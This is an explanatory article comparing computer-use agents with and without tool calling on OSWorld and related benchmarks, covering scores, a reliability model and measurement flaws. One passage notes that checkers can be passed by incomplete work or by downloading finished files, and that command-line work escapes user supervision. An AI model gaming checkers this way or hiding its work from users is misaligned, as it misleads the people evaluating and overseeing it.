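# Computer-use agents with and without tools: how tool calling changes measured success, and how to report it

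## What is a computer-use agent, and what counts as giving it tools?

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with the program that runs it, that carries out tasks on a computer by looking at the screen and acting on it. A user asks in plain language for a tidier spreadsheet or a new browser setting, and the agent works through the same windows and menus a person would use, known as the graphical user interface (GUI). Each click, keystroke, drag or scroll is a GUI action. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check after each one. They report a success rate, the share of tasks whose final computer state passes the check.

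Many of these agents can now also call tools. A tool call is a structured request that makes software do something without clicking, such as a function call, a script, or a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). This changes what the success rate measures. If an agent only clicks, the rate mostly reflects how well it reads and operates a screen, but if it has tools, the rate also depends on which tools somebody wrote and whether the agent picks them at the right moment. Comparing the two sensibly requires fairly exact definitions of "with tools" and "without tools", and "without tools" is harder to define.

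### One task, from request to check

*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the widely used OSWorld benchmark. One of its tasks is "Please help me install the autoDocstring extension in VS Code." VS Code is a source code editor, and autoDocstring is an add-on that writes documentation for Python functions.

The harness is the program that connects the model to the computer. It supplies the model with prompts, screenshots and any tools, carries out the model's actions, and limits the number of steps. It starts by sending the model the request and a screenshot. The model returns an action, such as pressing the key combination that opens the Extensions panel. The harness presses those keys on a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) and sends back a new screenshot. With the panel open, the model's next action is to type "autoDocstring" into the search box.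 The next screenshot shows a list of results, the model returns a click on Install, and another screenshot shows whether the click worked. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes the same cycle, which repeats until the model stops returning actions.

The model takes in text and images and outputs text. It can affect the computer only through actions that the harness is built to carry out. A single step can include several actions. Under the OSWorld prompt, the model writes actions as lines of Python that control the mouse and keyboard, and it can include several lines in one reply. OpenAI's interface also lets the model send several actions before the next screenshot.

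In OSWorld, the loop ends when the model signals that the task is done or impossible, or when it reaches its step budget, the largest number of actions it may take on one task. Xie and colleagues set that budget at 15 in their first experiments. After the loop ends, a script called a final-state checker inspects files and settings on the virtual machine. For VS Code tasks that concern the editor's own features, Xie and colleagues read the editor's internal state through its settings file and an extension they wrote. The script returns 1 for success, 0 for failure, and a fraction for some partly finished tasks.

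Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) use the same installation as their opening illustration in *OSWORLD-MCP*. The agent needs at least four steps by clicking, but only one with a tool called `install_extension`. It can also install the extension with a single shell command, `code --install-extension njpwerner.autodocstring`, which dev-tools-portal's *autoDocstring* page gives beside the instructions for clicking.

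All these routes leave the extension installed, and the checker examines only that final state. One script can therefore score runs with and without tools, which makes it possible to compare them, but a pass doesn't show which route the agent took. Dong (2026) also argues, in *OSWorld-Pro*, that judging only the end state hides how and why agents fail, and addresses this with more than 2,800 subgoals across about 300 tasks. A final-state checker gives the same failing result to an agent that types badly and one that clicks badly, even though they need different fixes.

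### What the agent can see and what it can do

An agent's "access" includes both the information that reaches the model and the requests that the harness will carry out, though people tend to speak of them as one thing.

In the simplest setup, screenshots are the model's only information about the screen. In OSWorld, each screenshot covers the whole screen, at 1920 by 1080 pixels by default, and the model has to recognize that a small grey shape is a button and work out the coordinates to click.

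A harness can add the accessibility tree, a text description of the screen's elements that operating systems and browsers produce for assistive technology such as screen readers. Each entry records an element's type (such as button, checkbox or paragraph), state and position. The raw tree of a desktop is usually more than a million tokens (the word fragments that models read) long, so Xie and colleagues filter it to keep only the tag, name, text, position and size of the elements that matter.

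The accessibility tree gives the agent no new way to act, but it can change the score considerably. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, completed 5.26% of the tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17% with the tree added. Google's Gemini-ProV fell from 5.80% to 3.48% with the same addition. The best agent, at 12.24%, was GPT-4 reading the tree as text, without screenshots. An experimenter who adds tools and an accessibility tree at the same time therefore cannot attribute the change in score to the tools.

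Application tools extend what the agent can do. They increasingly come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for applications to offer tools to AI models, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server presents a list of functions, each with a name, a short description and the values it needs. The model picks a function and fills in the values, and the server runs the function and returns the result as text. Jia and colleagues assembled 158 such tools for OSWorld, including ones that set the value of a spreadsheet cell, duplicate a slide, and turn part of a video into an animated image.

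Quite a few of those tools only read information. One lists the extensions installed in VS Code, and another returns the contents of a spreadsheet, which an agent would otherwise have to get from a screenshot. Jia and colleagues describe a run in which the user wants a photographed receipt as a PDF file. The agent first called the conversion tool with a guessed file name and got an error because no such file existed. It then called a tool that lists the contents of a folder, found the right name and converted the file. A set of MCP tools therefore expands both what an agent can observe and what it can do, regardless of what the designers intended.

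Code and shell access is the broadest kind of tool because the model can run any command it can write, while an MCP tool does only what its author built it to do. OpenAI's guide describes a harness in which the model writes and runs short scripts, and recommends it for work that needs loops or conditions. Those scripts can also control the browser or mouse, so even a click may be made through code.

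### The terminal on the screen

Even if the harness offers no tools, only mouse and keyboard, the agent can still install the extension by command line. On Ubuntu, the version of Linux that OSWorld mainly uses, pressing Ctrl, Alt and T together opens a terminal, a window for typing shell commands. The agent can open one, type the installation command given above and press Enter, using only GUI actions.

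This loophole is plausible. Xie and colleagues use that key combination as an example of an action, they count the terminal among the applications their tasks cover, and their standard prompt includes the machine's password in case the model needs administrator rights. The distinction is equally unclear in the other direction, because one of the 158 tools of Jia and colleagues, `open_shell`, only opens a terminal window.

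"Without tools" could therefore mean that the harness accepts no tool calls, or that the agent never uses a command line by any route. The second reading is stricter. It would require the experimenter to block the terminal, which would rule out tasks that are about the terminal. The first is easier to apply, because it depends on the harness and not on what the agent does, and it fits the ordinary OSWorld set-up. However, it means that some agents "without tools" will type shell commands. They will be at a disadvantage to agents with a shell tool, which returns the output as text in a single step, because an agent at the screen must open the terminal window, type the command, and read the result from a screenshot.

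### GUI-only, tools-only and hybrid

On the looser reading, three settings cover most experiments. In the GUI-only setting, the agent may act only through the screen. Jia and colleagues allow eleven operations in this setting, including clicking, typing, dragging, scrolling, waiting and ending the task, and nothing in that list prevents the agent from opening a terminal. In the tools-only setting, the agent may make tool calls but may not take GUI actions. In the hybrid setting, it may choose either at each step.

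In a hybrid run, an agent may combine tool calls with actions on the screen. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, for example, an agent asked to hide certain folders in VS Code's file list first called a tool that changes the relevant setting, then clicked once on the screen, then declared the task finished. An agent may also never call the tools that the harness offers. The hybrid score therefore describes an agent that was able to call tools, whether or not it called any.

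The meaning of a comparison depends on which two settings it uses. Going from GUI-only to hybrid adds tools to the screen. The agent can still do everything it could before, so the comparison measures how the extra options affect an agent that must also choose among them. Going from GUI-only to tools-only replaces the screen with tools, and a task may become impossible if nobody supplied a suitable tool, however capable the model is. For example, Jia and colleagues built no MCP servers for the image editor GIMP or the email program Thunderbird because of constraints in the software versions that OSWorld uses. A hybrid agent with their tools can still create a mail filter in Thunderbird by clicking, but a tools-only agent would have no tool made for this. A low tools-only score may therefore reflect a short tool list, and an agent that scores well might have done even better with the screen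 too.

### OSWorld and its 2025 revision

OSWorld has 369 tasks on Ubuntu. They involve Chrome, the VLC media player, Thunderbird, VS Code, GIMP, LibreOffice's spreadsheet, document and slide programs, and basic utilities such as the file manager and the terminal. Of the tasks, 268 use a single application and 101 require several. Xie and colleagues took most of the tasks from forums, tutorials and help pages, where real users had asked about such things, and spent about 1,800 hours of work on the set. Thirty tasks are deliberately impossible, often because the feature does not exist, and the agent succeeds by saying so. Eight others depend on Google Drive and often fail to start properly because of problems with network and account access. The *OSWorld* page maintained by XLANG Lab, the research group behind the benchmark, allows evaluators to leave those eight out, so many results cover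 361 tasks.

Every task starts from a prepared state, with certain files in place and programs open. At the end, one of 134 evaluation functions, chosen for that task, checks the result. Many of these functions compare a finished file with a reference copy. Others check whether browser cookies were deleted, or use the accessibility tree to check whether an unsent email has the right addresses.

When the benchmark appeared, the best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%. The people were computer science students who had not used the software before, so practised users might complete more.

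Checkers of this kind become less reliable over time, and some were wrong from the start. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that outside institutions had pointed out about 300 problems. Websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some checkers rejected valid solutions. For example, one task asked for a customised VS Code background. The group had marked it impossible because the editor has no adequate built-in option, but agents could do it by installing an extension. About ten people spent two months on repairs. Where they could, they changed only the checker, to keep old and new scores roughly continuous. They also moved the test machines to Amazon's cloud service, where up to 50 can run at once.

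The revised benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, was released on 28 July 2025. XLANG Lab asks researchers who use it to compare their scores only with other OSWorld-Verified scores, not with those from the old version. The human score of 72% still dates from 2024. The announcement includes no repeat of the human test with the repaired checkers, so 72% is only a rough reference point for scores on the revised benchmark.

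The best agent at the time of the revision reached 60.76%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August 2026, lists the highest officially verified score since then as 90.2%, achieved by the Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework that can act through code as well as through the screen. XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, and developers have begun to report on that instead. Its scores are not directly comparable with the older ones, and they also depend on the scoring method. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with credit for partly finished tasks and 41.7% under strict scoring.

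## Why can a tool call succeed where clicking fails?

An agent needs a long series of clicks and keystrokes to change a whole column of a LibreOffice spreadsheet through the screen, but only one call with a suitable tool. *ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why clicking is fragile on long tasks, where an early mistake carries over into later steps. If the agent selects column C instead of column D, the file will be wrong even if it makes every later keystroke correctly.

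Scripts can take far fewer steps than clicking. In *CoAct-1*, Song, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that passes some subtasks to a model that writes scripts and others to a model that clicks. The agent averaged 1.14 steps per solved task when limited to scripts and 11.20 when limited to clicks. These averages cover different tasks, because the script-only version solved fewer, presumably the ones that suited scripts. Steps also vary in how much they do, since one script can replace fifty clicks.

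Song and colleagues also found that runs with more actions failed more often. This is consistent with each extra action being another chance to err, but failure also makes runs longer. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of web agents, found that three of the agents took nearly twice as many steps on tasks they failed as on tasks they completed, mainly because they repeated actions or met unexpected pop-up windows.

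### Buttons, budgets and text

A tool call doesn't require the agent to find anything on the screen. To click, the agent must turn an intention such as "click the blue Open button" into screen coordinates, a step researchers call grounding. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) studied grounding in an agent named GTA1 on 39 OSWorld tasks. GTA1 uses one model to plan and another to supply coordinates, so its planning errors can be told apart from its grounding errors. In 23% of its failures, the plan was right but the coordinates were wrong.

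One of those tasks was to make Bing the default search engine. The planning model correctly chose to click the list of search engines in the settings, but from step 23 to step 41 the coordinates kept landing around the browser's tab bar. The agent spent 72 of its 100 steps in ten such loops and failed when it ran out of steps. The 23% comes from a small sample and a single agent from 2025, so it is a poor guide to how often current agents miss. Still, any agent that clicks by coordinates can fail this way.

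Agents can also run out of steps without making any particular mistake. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, gave the same 440 desktop tasks to agents that could use only the screen and to agents that could use only a supplied set of commands. One task was to draw a four-page diagram in draw.io, with named pages, labelled shapes and connecting lines. The command agents created the pages and shapes directly. The screen agents had to place, label and connect each shape by hand, and they reached their step limit with most of the diagram missing. Some of those runs might have succeeded with a higher limit, so failures like these partly reflect how much work fits into one step.

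Tools also return text, which is easier to interpret than an image. After a click, the model must work out from the pixels whether anything changed. After a shell command in *CUA-Master* (2026), the model gets the command's output, any error messages and a status showing whether the command ran properly. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) similarly says that a screenshot holds more information but a command's exit code is much less ambiguous.

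Text also takes up less of the model's context than screenshots do. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) put one screenshot at roughly 2,000 tokens, and their harness normally shows the model only the last four, while keeping a text record of earlier steps. The agent therefore loses a figure it saw on the screen ten steps ago unless it wrote the figure down. This may explain a result on phones in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), where no screen agent completed more than 11% of the tasks that involve several apps. The paper suggests that agents lose track of information when each step shows a single screenshot, but this is an interpretation of the scores that was not tested separately. The tasks also came from a set designed to favour commands.

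### What tools leave out

Of the 361 OSWorld tasks that Jia and colleagues examined, 111 had no tool that would make the work more efficient, even with 158 tools available. A tool may also fail on the file at hand. In one task from Zhou and colleagues, the agent had to change the labels of four objects in FreeCAD, a program for designing three-dimensional parts. The supplied command tried to read FreeCAD's own file format as a different format and crashed. The agent found no other command for changing labels and declared the task impossible, although a user can edit a label on the screen in the object's properties.

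Missing functions can also lead an agent to guess. In another task, the agent had to change the default sample format in Audacity, an audio editor. The supplied commands did not cover Audacity's general preferences, so the agent picked a setting with a plausible name and assumed it was the right one. Audacity stored the real preference elsewhere, so the default format did not change.

A graphical interface also fills in details that the task instructions leave out. Zhou and colleagues asked for a sphere in a FreeCAD document, with a radius of 15 mm and the label "Planet". FreeCAD gives each object an internal name as well as a visible label. When a user adds a sphere through the menus, FreeCAD automatically sets the internal name to "Sphere". The command agent created an object with the internal name "Planet". The checker found no object named "Sphere", so it also failed the checks on type,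 radius and label.

A tool call normally gives no visual confirmation. Fan and colleagues trained a small model to call tools more often, and 98 to 100% of its calls ran without an error. But none of its 23 find-and-replace calls that used text patterns and none of its 16 file conversions had the intended effect. The server reported success even when a pattern had matched nothing. An agent that looked at the document afterwards might have noticed.

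An agent with a screen may still not check its work. In another Audacity task, a screen agent correctly created three labels and then had to export them to a text file. It clicked through an export dialog and declared the task finished, but the file did not exist.

### When is one call better than twelve clicks?

A simplified model helps to weigh these advantages against the risk that the call itself fails. Suppose a task takes twenty GUI actions, each action succeeds 97% of the time regardless of the others, and a single error makes the task fail. The agent then succeeds with probability 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. If one tool call that works 95% of the time replaces twelve of those actions, eight actions remain, and the probability of success rises to 0.97⁸ × 0.95, or about 74%.

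The call is less reliable than any single click, but it replaces twelve clicks, and the chance that all twelve work is only 0.97¹², or about 69%. The call helps if its reliability is above 69%. More generally, a call with reliability *q* that replaces *k* actions of reliability *p* helps when *q* is greater than *p*ᵏ.

The break-even point depends heavily on how well the agent clicks:

| Reliability of each GUI action | Twenty actions | Eight actions and one call at 95% | Reliability the call must exceed |
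|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 63% | 54% |
| 97% | 54% | 74% | 69% |
| 99% | 82% | 88% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% | 99% |

The same tool raises success by 27 percentage points for an agent that clicks poorly and lowers it by about four for one that clicks almost perfectly. The effect also depends on how many actions the call replaces. If each action succeeds 97% of the time, a call that replaces a single click helps only if it is more than 97% reliable, so a 95% reliable call would lower the success rate.

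Twenty actions is a realistic length for an agent's run. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out the smallest number of actions a person would need for each OSWorld task. The average was 3.6 actions in VS Code, 7.5 in LibreOffice's document program and 13.2 in its spreadsheet program. They found that leading agents took at least 2.7 times as many steps as necessary, which comes to about twenty for an average document task.

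The assumption that every error is fatal is much less realistic, because agents often notice a wrong menu and close it. Even GTA1 got out of its grounding loops 54% of the time in long runs that ended in failure. If an agent repairs half of its faulty clicks, the effective reliability rises from 97% to 98.5%. Twenty actions then succeed 74% of the time, and eight actions plus the call succeed 84% of the time. The gain from the call falls from 20 points to 10, and the call must now be more than 83% reliable to help. Repairs also take extra steps, which this calculation does not include.

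Errors are not independent either. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, describe the same independent-step model and object that "a confused agent tends to stay confused". Differences between tasks have a similar effect. Suppose the agent clicks at 99% on half of the tasks and at 95% on the other half, for the same 97% average. Its success rate on twenty-action tasks is then 59%, not 54%, and the call raises it to 75%. Most of that gain comes from the tasks with difficult screens. The average reliability of clicks is therefore not enough to decide whether a tool is worth having on a particular task.

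Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the decline in success on longer tasks can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hard tasks tend to fail early, so the runs that survive are mostly on easy tasks, and the overall failure rate falls even if it is constant within every task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work explained results on a set of research-engineering tasks well. Zhao's objection applies to Ord's later conclusion, in 2026, that the failure rate probably falls during a task.

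Zhao also ran four experiments in which two AI models worked through step-by-step problems of different lengths. On average, the models did worse on the same opening steps when those steps belonged to a problem twice as long. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read. If this carries over to computer use, which Zhao did not test, a tool that shortens a task might also make the remaining clicks more reliable, and the simple model would understate the tool's value.

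The tool call's 95% success rate could mean that the call fails at random one time in twenty, or that it always fails on one kind of request. The find-and-replace calls above failed every time, and repeating a call like that does not help.

### How much of OSWorld needs the screen?

These advantages matter for a benchmark only if its tasks let an agent use them. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published Brand and Burnham's review of OSWorld, *What does OSWorld tell us about AI's ability to use computers?* One of them inspected every task and judged whether an agent could complete it using only a terminal, or could replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. The other gave a second opinion on a random sample. Their published percentages are generally based on the rate at which both agreed.

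By their count, about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. Some explicitly require one, such as a request to force a frozen program to quit "from the command line". Others, such as installing a VS Code extension from a file, leave the method open.

In about another 30% of tasks, scripts can replace much of the clicking. Many of these are spreadsheet tasks, because Python has libraries that edit spreadsheet files directly. In one, the agent must fill every blank cell in B1:E30 with the value above it. The spreadsheet is open on the screen but the user doesn't name the file, so the agent has to find out which file it is. A short script can then do the rest.

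So almost half of the benchmark requires little or no use of the graphical interface. This estimate rests on the judgment of two people, one of whom saw only a sample, and it doesn't measure how often agents take the shortcut or how many points they gain from it. The median task needs only six actions, and about 12% of tasks need more than twenty, so an agent that clicks efficiently would seldom have twelve actions to replace. One of the longer tasks, grading multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104 actions.

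Brand and Burnham noticed that agents with code tools scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard, and that many of them used Python libraries. Some agents without a code tool did the same. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, had to collect contact details from a set of documents into a spreadsheet table. Its harness had no tool for running code, but the model installed openpyxl and pandas, two Python libraries for working with spreadsheets and tables, presumably through the terminal window that a GUI-only agent can still open. Brand and Burnham did not count how often agents without a code tool do this.

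### Is bypassing the screen legitimate?

OSWorld's checkers examine the final state, so an agent that fills a column correctly gets full credit whether it typed the values or ran a script. That seems right for a user who wanted the column filled. Epoch AI treats terminal use as an ordinary part of using a computer, and Song and colleagues designed their agent specifically to bypass slow sequences of clicks.

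Abhyankar and colleagues were stricter when they wrote their reference solutions. Outside the operating-system tasks, they avoided scripts unless the task's original source used one, because they did not expect a typical user to write scripts. This makes sense for estimating how many actions a person needs, but it is a weaker reason to mark down an agent for using a script, since a user who delegates a task doesn't have to write the script.

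Users may have other reasons to care whether an agent clicks or runs commands. *ClawGUI* (2026) notes that users can watch an agent click but can't observe command-line operations or intervene in them. Commands can also have larger consequences and be harder to undo, according to *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*. If a user wants to supervise the work, a correct final file doesn't show that the agent did what the user wanted.

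Giving scripts and clicks equal credit is a problem when people read the score as a measure of skill with the screen. Filling 120 cells with a script is almost no evidence of whether the agent could have selected them on screen. Zhou and colleagues note that when agents mix methods freely, it is hard to tell whether a success came from the interface or from going around it. They therefore told their screen agents not to open a terminal, even by clicking, and told their command agents not to edit the files directly. Those rules suit a comparison of two interfaces, but they would make a poor test of what an agent can get done for someone who doesn't mind which method it uses.

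A checker is also faulty if it tests less than the user asked for. Epoch AI describes a task in which a spreadsheet is magnified to 260% and the user wants to zoom out "a little bit". The checker accepts any reduction, even to an unusable 10%. A script could accidentally pass because of a similar gap, for instance by producing the right values while deleting a chart that the checker never inspects. An agent could even find the benchmark online and download the finished file, though Brand and Burnham knew of no agent that had done so.

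In practice, checkers do not always treat the two routes equally. The FreeCAD task specified a sphere labelled "Planet" but no internal name, yet the checker required the internal name that the menus assign. An agent that used the menus would have met this requirement without knowing about it, while the command agent had to guess the name.

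## How much does success rise when the same agent is offered tools?

An experimenter can measure what tools add by running one agent twice on the same tasks and offering it tools only the second time. Early evidence was less direct. In 2025, researchers reported notable gains for agents that combined clicking with scripts, such as CoAct-1. But leaderboards compare such agents with others that use different models and harnesses, so a gap between two entries could have several causes. Jia and colleagues considered these comparisons unfair and built OSWorld-MCP, in which every agent can run with and without the same tools. They measured gains from less than 2 percentage points to more than 12, depending on the agent.

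### One agent, two settings

OSWorld-MCP has 158 tools covering seven applications. Reviewers checked its 361 tasks by hand and marked 250 on which at least one tool could save substantial work. The other 111 had no such tool. Of all 361 tasks, 153 involve several rounds of tool calls.

Jia and colleagues ran six models in one harness, taken from the GUI-Owl agent. In the hybrid setting, they offered each model only the tools for the application in use. They also tested Agent-S2.5, a framework in which OpenAI's o3 plans and a separate model, UI-TARS-1.5-72B, finds the coordinates to click. For each agent and setting, they tried limits of 15 and 50 steps and averaged three runs.

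Using one harness for all six models prevents differences between harnesses from affecting the comparison, but that harness may not suit every model equally well. Jia and colleagues warn that some models may score differently under OSWorld's original set-up. A very low GUI-only score may therefore partly reflect a poor fit between model and harness, in which case some of the gain from tools comes from avoiding a problem that another harness would not have caused.

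### The results, as revised

The preprint and the final paper report different results. In the preprint, from late 2025, tools raised o3's score from 8.3% to 20.4% at 15 steps. In the abstract of the final paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Jia and colleagues give 17.6% instead of 20.4%. Between the two versions, the GUI-only score for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet at 50 steps fell from 40.1% to 38.9% and its score with tools rose from 43.3% to 45.0%, so its gain from tools nearly doubled, from 3.2 points to 6.1.

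The leaderboard in Jia and colleagues' code repository matches the new abstract. Its scores with tools differ from the older figures for all six models but not for Agent-S2.5. Jia and colleagues give no reason for the changes in either the abstract or the repository. The project website still lists the older figures.

The table below uses the revised scores with tools and the preprint's GUI-only scores, except for Claude's GUI-only score at 50 steps, which is the revised 38.9%.

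| Agent | GUI-only, 15 steps | Hybrid, 15 steps | Gain in points | GUI-only, 50 steps | Hybrid, 50 steps | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 8.3% | 17.6% | 9.3 | 12.8% | 24.1% | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 17.4% | 10.0 | 13.3% | 25.7% | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4% | 14.5% | 3.1 | 13.9% | 15.6% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.4% | 32.8% | 7.4 | 33.8% | 39.5% | 5.7 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 27.9% | 30.7% | 2.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 4.2 |
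| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 36.1% | 5.9 | 38.9% | 45.0% | 6.1 |
| Agent-S2.5 | 36.7% | 42.1% | 5.4 | 47.1% | 49.5% | 2.4 |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, 9 to 12 points, and both did very badly when they could only click. The four agents that started above 25% gained between 2.4 and 7.4 points. In the preprint those four had gained between 2.4 and 5.9, and o3 and Gemini between 12 and 14, so the revision narrowed the difference between the two groups.

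Part of that difference arises because an agent that fails 87% of its tasks has more failures for tools to fix. At 50 steps, tools removed about 14% of Gemini's failures, 10% of Claude's and 5% of Agent-S2.5's. The ranking is much the same on this measure, but Claude is closer to Gemini than when gains are measured in percentage points.

Agent-S2.5 helps explain why o3 gained so much from tools. The framework uses o3 as its planner, yet at 15 steps it completed 36.7% of the tasks by clicking, while o3 alone completed 8.3%. Evidently o3 could plan many of these tasks but couldn't carry them out on the screen. Once another model handled the coordinates, tools added only 2.4 points at 50 steps, compared with 11.3 for o3 alone. This isn't a controlled test, because the framework differs from the plain harness in other ways too. But the result fits the earlier calculation, in which the same tool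 helped an agent that clicked poorly far more than one that clicked well.

An agent that clicks poorly has much to gain from tools, but only if it can use them. Qwen2.5-VL started at about the same level as o3 and Gemini but gained only 1.7 points at 50 steps. With tools, its average rose from 30.5 steps per task to 39.0, while o3's fell from 44.8 to 33.0.

Tools added more under the 15-step budget than under the 50-step budget for only three of the seven agents, which suggests that they don't help mainly by saving steps. Still, tools made up for much of the difference between the budgets. Claude completed 36.1% of the tasks with tools and 15 steps, compared with 38.9% without tools and 50 steps. o3 did better with tools and 15 steps than without tools and 50 steps.

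### Gains where no tool should help

The 111 tasks without a labour-saving tool provide a rough check. If tools raise scores by replacing difficult clicking, success should rise on the 250 marked tasks and stay about the same on the others. The preprint, which gives the two groups separately, has these changes at 50 steps:

| Agent | Change on the 250 marked tasks | Change on the other 111 |
|---|---|---|
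| OpenAI o3 | +18.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +18.0 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.6 | +3.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | +5.1 | +5.8 |
| Seed1.5-VL | +4.9 | +3.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | +4.2 | +1.4 |
| Agent-S2.5 | +2.5 | +2.3 |

o3 behaved as expected, and Gemini nearly did. For the stronger agents the pattern is much less clear. Qwen3-VL gained slightly more where no tool was supposed to help, and Agent-S2.5 gained about the same on both groups. If the 111 tasks were a true control group, tools would have added less than 3 points on the marked tasks for each of the four stronger agents.

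Jia and colleagues offer two reasons why the 111 tasks may not be a true control group. A tool that saves no steps may still make a task easier, and a list of tools may help the model rule out wrong approaches. Some agents did use tools on these tasks. By the preprint's figures, Qwen3-VL completed about 12 of them after calling at least one tool. Jia and colleagues did not test either explanation, and the gain of 5.8 points could also be due to chance, because it amounts to only about six of the 111 tasks. The later revision may also have changed this breakdown.

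### What the Tool Invocation Rate measures

Jia and colleagues also wanted to know whether agents call tools at the right times. Their measure is the Tool Invocation Rate, or TIR:

TIR = (*a* + *b*) / (*A* + *B*)

*A* is the number of tasks marked as helped by tools (250), and *B* is the number of other tasks (111). The agent completed *a* of the marked tasks with at least one tool call and *b* of the other tasks with none.

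Tool invocation rate does not measure the share of tasks on which an agent calls a tool, though its name suggests that it does. The preprint's abstract reports low tool invocation rates even for the strongest models, at "only 36.3%", and the ICLR abstract changes the figure to 33.3%. Fan and colleagues cite the 36.3% figure as the share of tasks on which strong models invoke tools.

Claude 4 Sonnet's "tool invocation rate" at 50 steps was 36.3%, or about 131 tasks when calculated from the preprint's percentages. Claude called a tool and succeeded on about 88 of them. The rate also counts the other 43, about a third of the total, on which Claude succeeded without calling any tool, because those tasks had no tool marked as helpful.

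The rate also leaves out every failed task, including those where the agent called a tool. Claude failed 56.7% of the tasks in that setting. From the published figures, we can tell only that it called a tool on between 27% of all tasks, if it never called one on a task it failed, and 83%, if it always did.

An agent could have a moderate TIR without using tools. In the preprint, Claude completed 44.1% of the 111 unmarked tasks when it could only click, which by itself would give a TIR of 13.6%, higher than the 9.3% of Qwen2.5-VL with tools at 50 steps. Conversely, an agent that called a suitable tool on all 250 marked tasks but failed every task would have a TIR of zero.

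Every task that counts toward TIR is also a success, so TIR can never exceed accuracy. An agent that completes more tasks will usually complete more of the ones that count toward TIR, even if tools contribute nothing to its success. One of the main findings of Jia and colleagues, that TIR and accuracy rise together, is therefore weaker support for the design of their tools than they claim.

In the revised figures, TIR was between 60% and 76% of accuracy for all seven agents at both budgets, although accuracy itself ranged from 14.5% to 49.5%. The two measures are therefore closely tied, and they would correlate perfectly if this proportion were the same for every agent. The proportion is more informative than TIR because it gives the share of an agent's successes that followed the reviewers' labels. At 50 steps it rises somewhat with accuracy, from 60% for Qwen2.5-VL to 74% for Claude and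 71% for Agent-S2.5, but at 15 steps there is little pattern.

TIR still counts the tasks that an agent both completed and handled as the reviewers expected. It can't measure how often agents use tools, or whether using them more would help. Counting tool use directly is simple, and Fan and colleagues did so in their own experiments. Their better model called a tool on 55 of 309 tasks, or 17.8%.

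### MCPWorld and the value of tools on long tasks

In *MCPWorld*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared all three settings on 201 tasks in ten open-source applications, including VS Code, the 3D program Blender and the flashcard program Anki. They used open-source software so that their checker could watch for events inside an application, such as a function call that marks the end of a task. The agent, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had 300 seconds for each attempt.

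The hybrid agent completed 75.12% of the tasks, the GUI-only agent 70.65% and the tools-only agent 53.23%. The "GUI-only" agent could also run shell commands through a tool, so the 4.5-point difference between it and the hybrid agent, or nine tasks, is what application tools added for an agent that already had a screen and a shell. An agent limited to the screen might have gained more from them.

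Yan and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the number of GUI steps a person needed:

| GUI steps for a person | Tasks | Screen and shell | Application tools only | All of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 73 | 90.4% | 63.0% | 90.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 83 | 72.3% | 51.8% | 74.7% |
| More than 10 | 45 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 51.1% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the longest tasks, where the hybrid agent completed 23 of 45 and the agent without application tools completed 16. On the shortest tasks, the tools made no difference. One would expect this if a tool call helps by replacing a long series of clicks. Jia and colleagues saw a similar effect in their preprint. On tasks that involve four rounds of tool calls, Claude 4 Sonnet completed none by clicking and 16.7% with tools.

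In MCPWorld's results table, success on tasks of 5 to 10 steps rose from 72.3% to 74.7% when the agent had application tools. Yan and colleagues write that it fell, and they suggest that long tool descriptions distracted the model. The table is more likely to be right, because its rows add up to the 151 successes behind the overall rate of 75.12%, and they wouldn't if success on these tasks had fallen. MCPWorld therefore gives no good evidence that tools lowered success in any range of task lengths.

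The reasons for failure suggest that the tools helped mainly by saving time. Without application tools, the agent ran out of time on about 11 tasks, compared with one for the hybrid agent. This drop is about as large as the whole gain in success. Failures that Yan and colleagues attributed to limited reasoning hardly changed, from about 43 to 41. With a longer time limit, the agent might have completed some of those 11 tasks without the tools, and the measured gain would have been smaller.

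The tools-only agent scored low mostly because the tools had gaps. Nearly half of its failures came from functions the tools did not cover, which the hybrid agent could often perform through the screen.

### Do newer agents still gain?

The models in these two studies date from 2025, and computer-use agents have since become much better at operating a GUI. The highest GUI-only score in OSWorld-MCP was 47.1%. In Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified results from August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0% without an accessibility tree or a separate way to run code. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the harness and step budget differ, but an agent that already completes 86% of the tasks can gain at most 14 points from tools.

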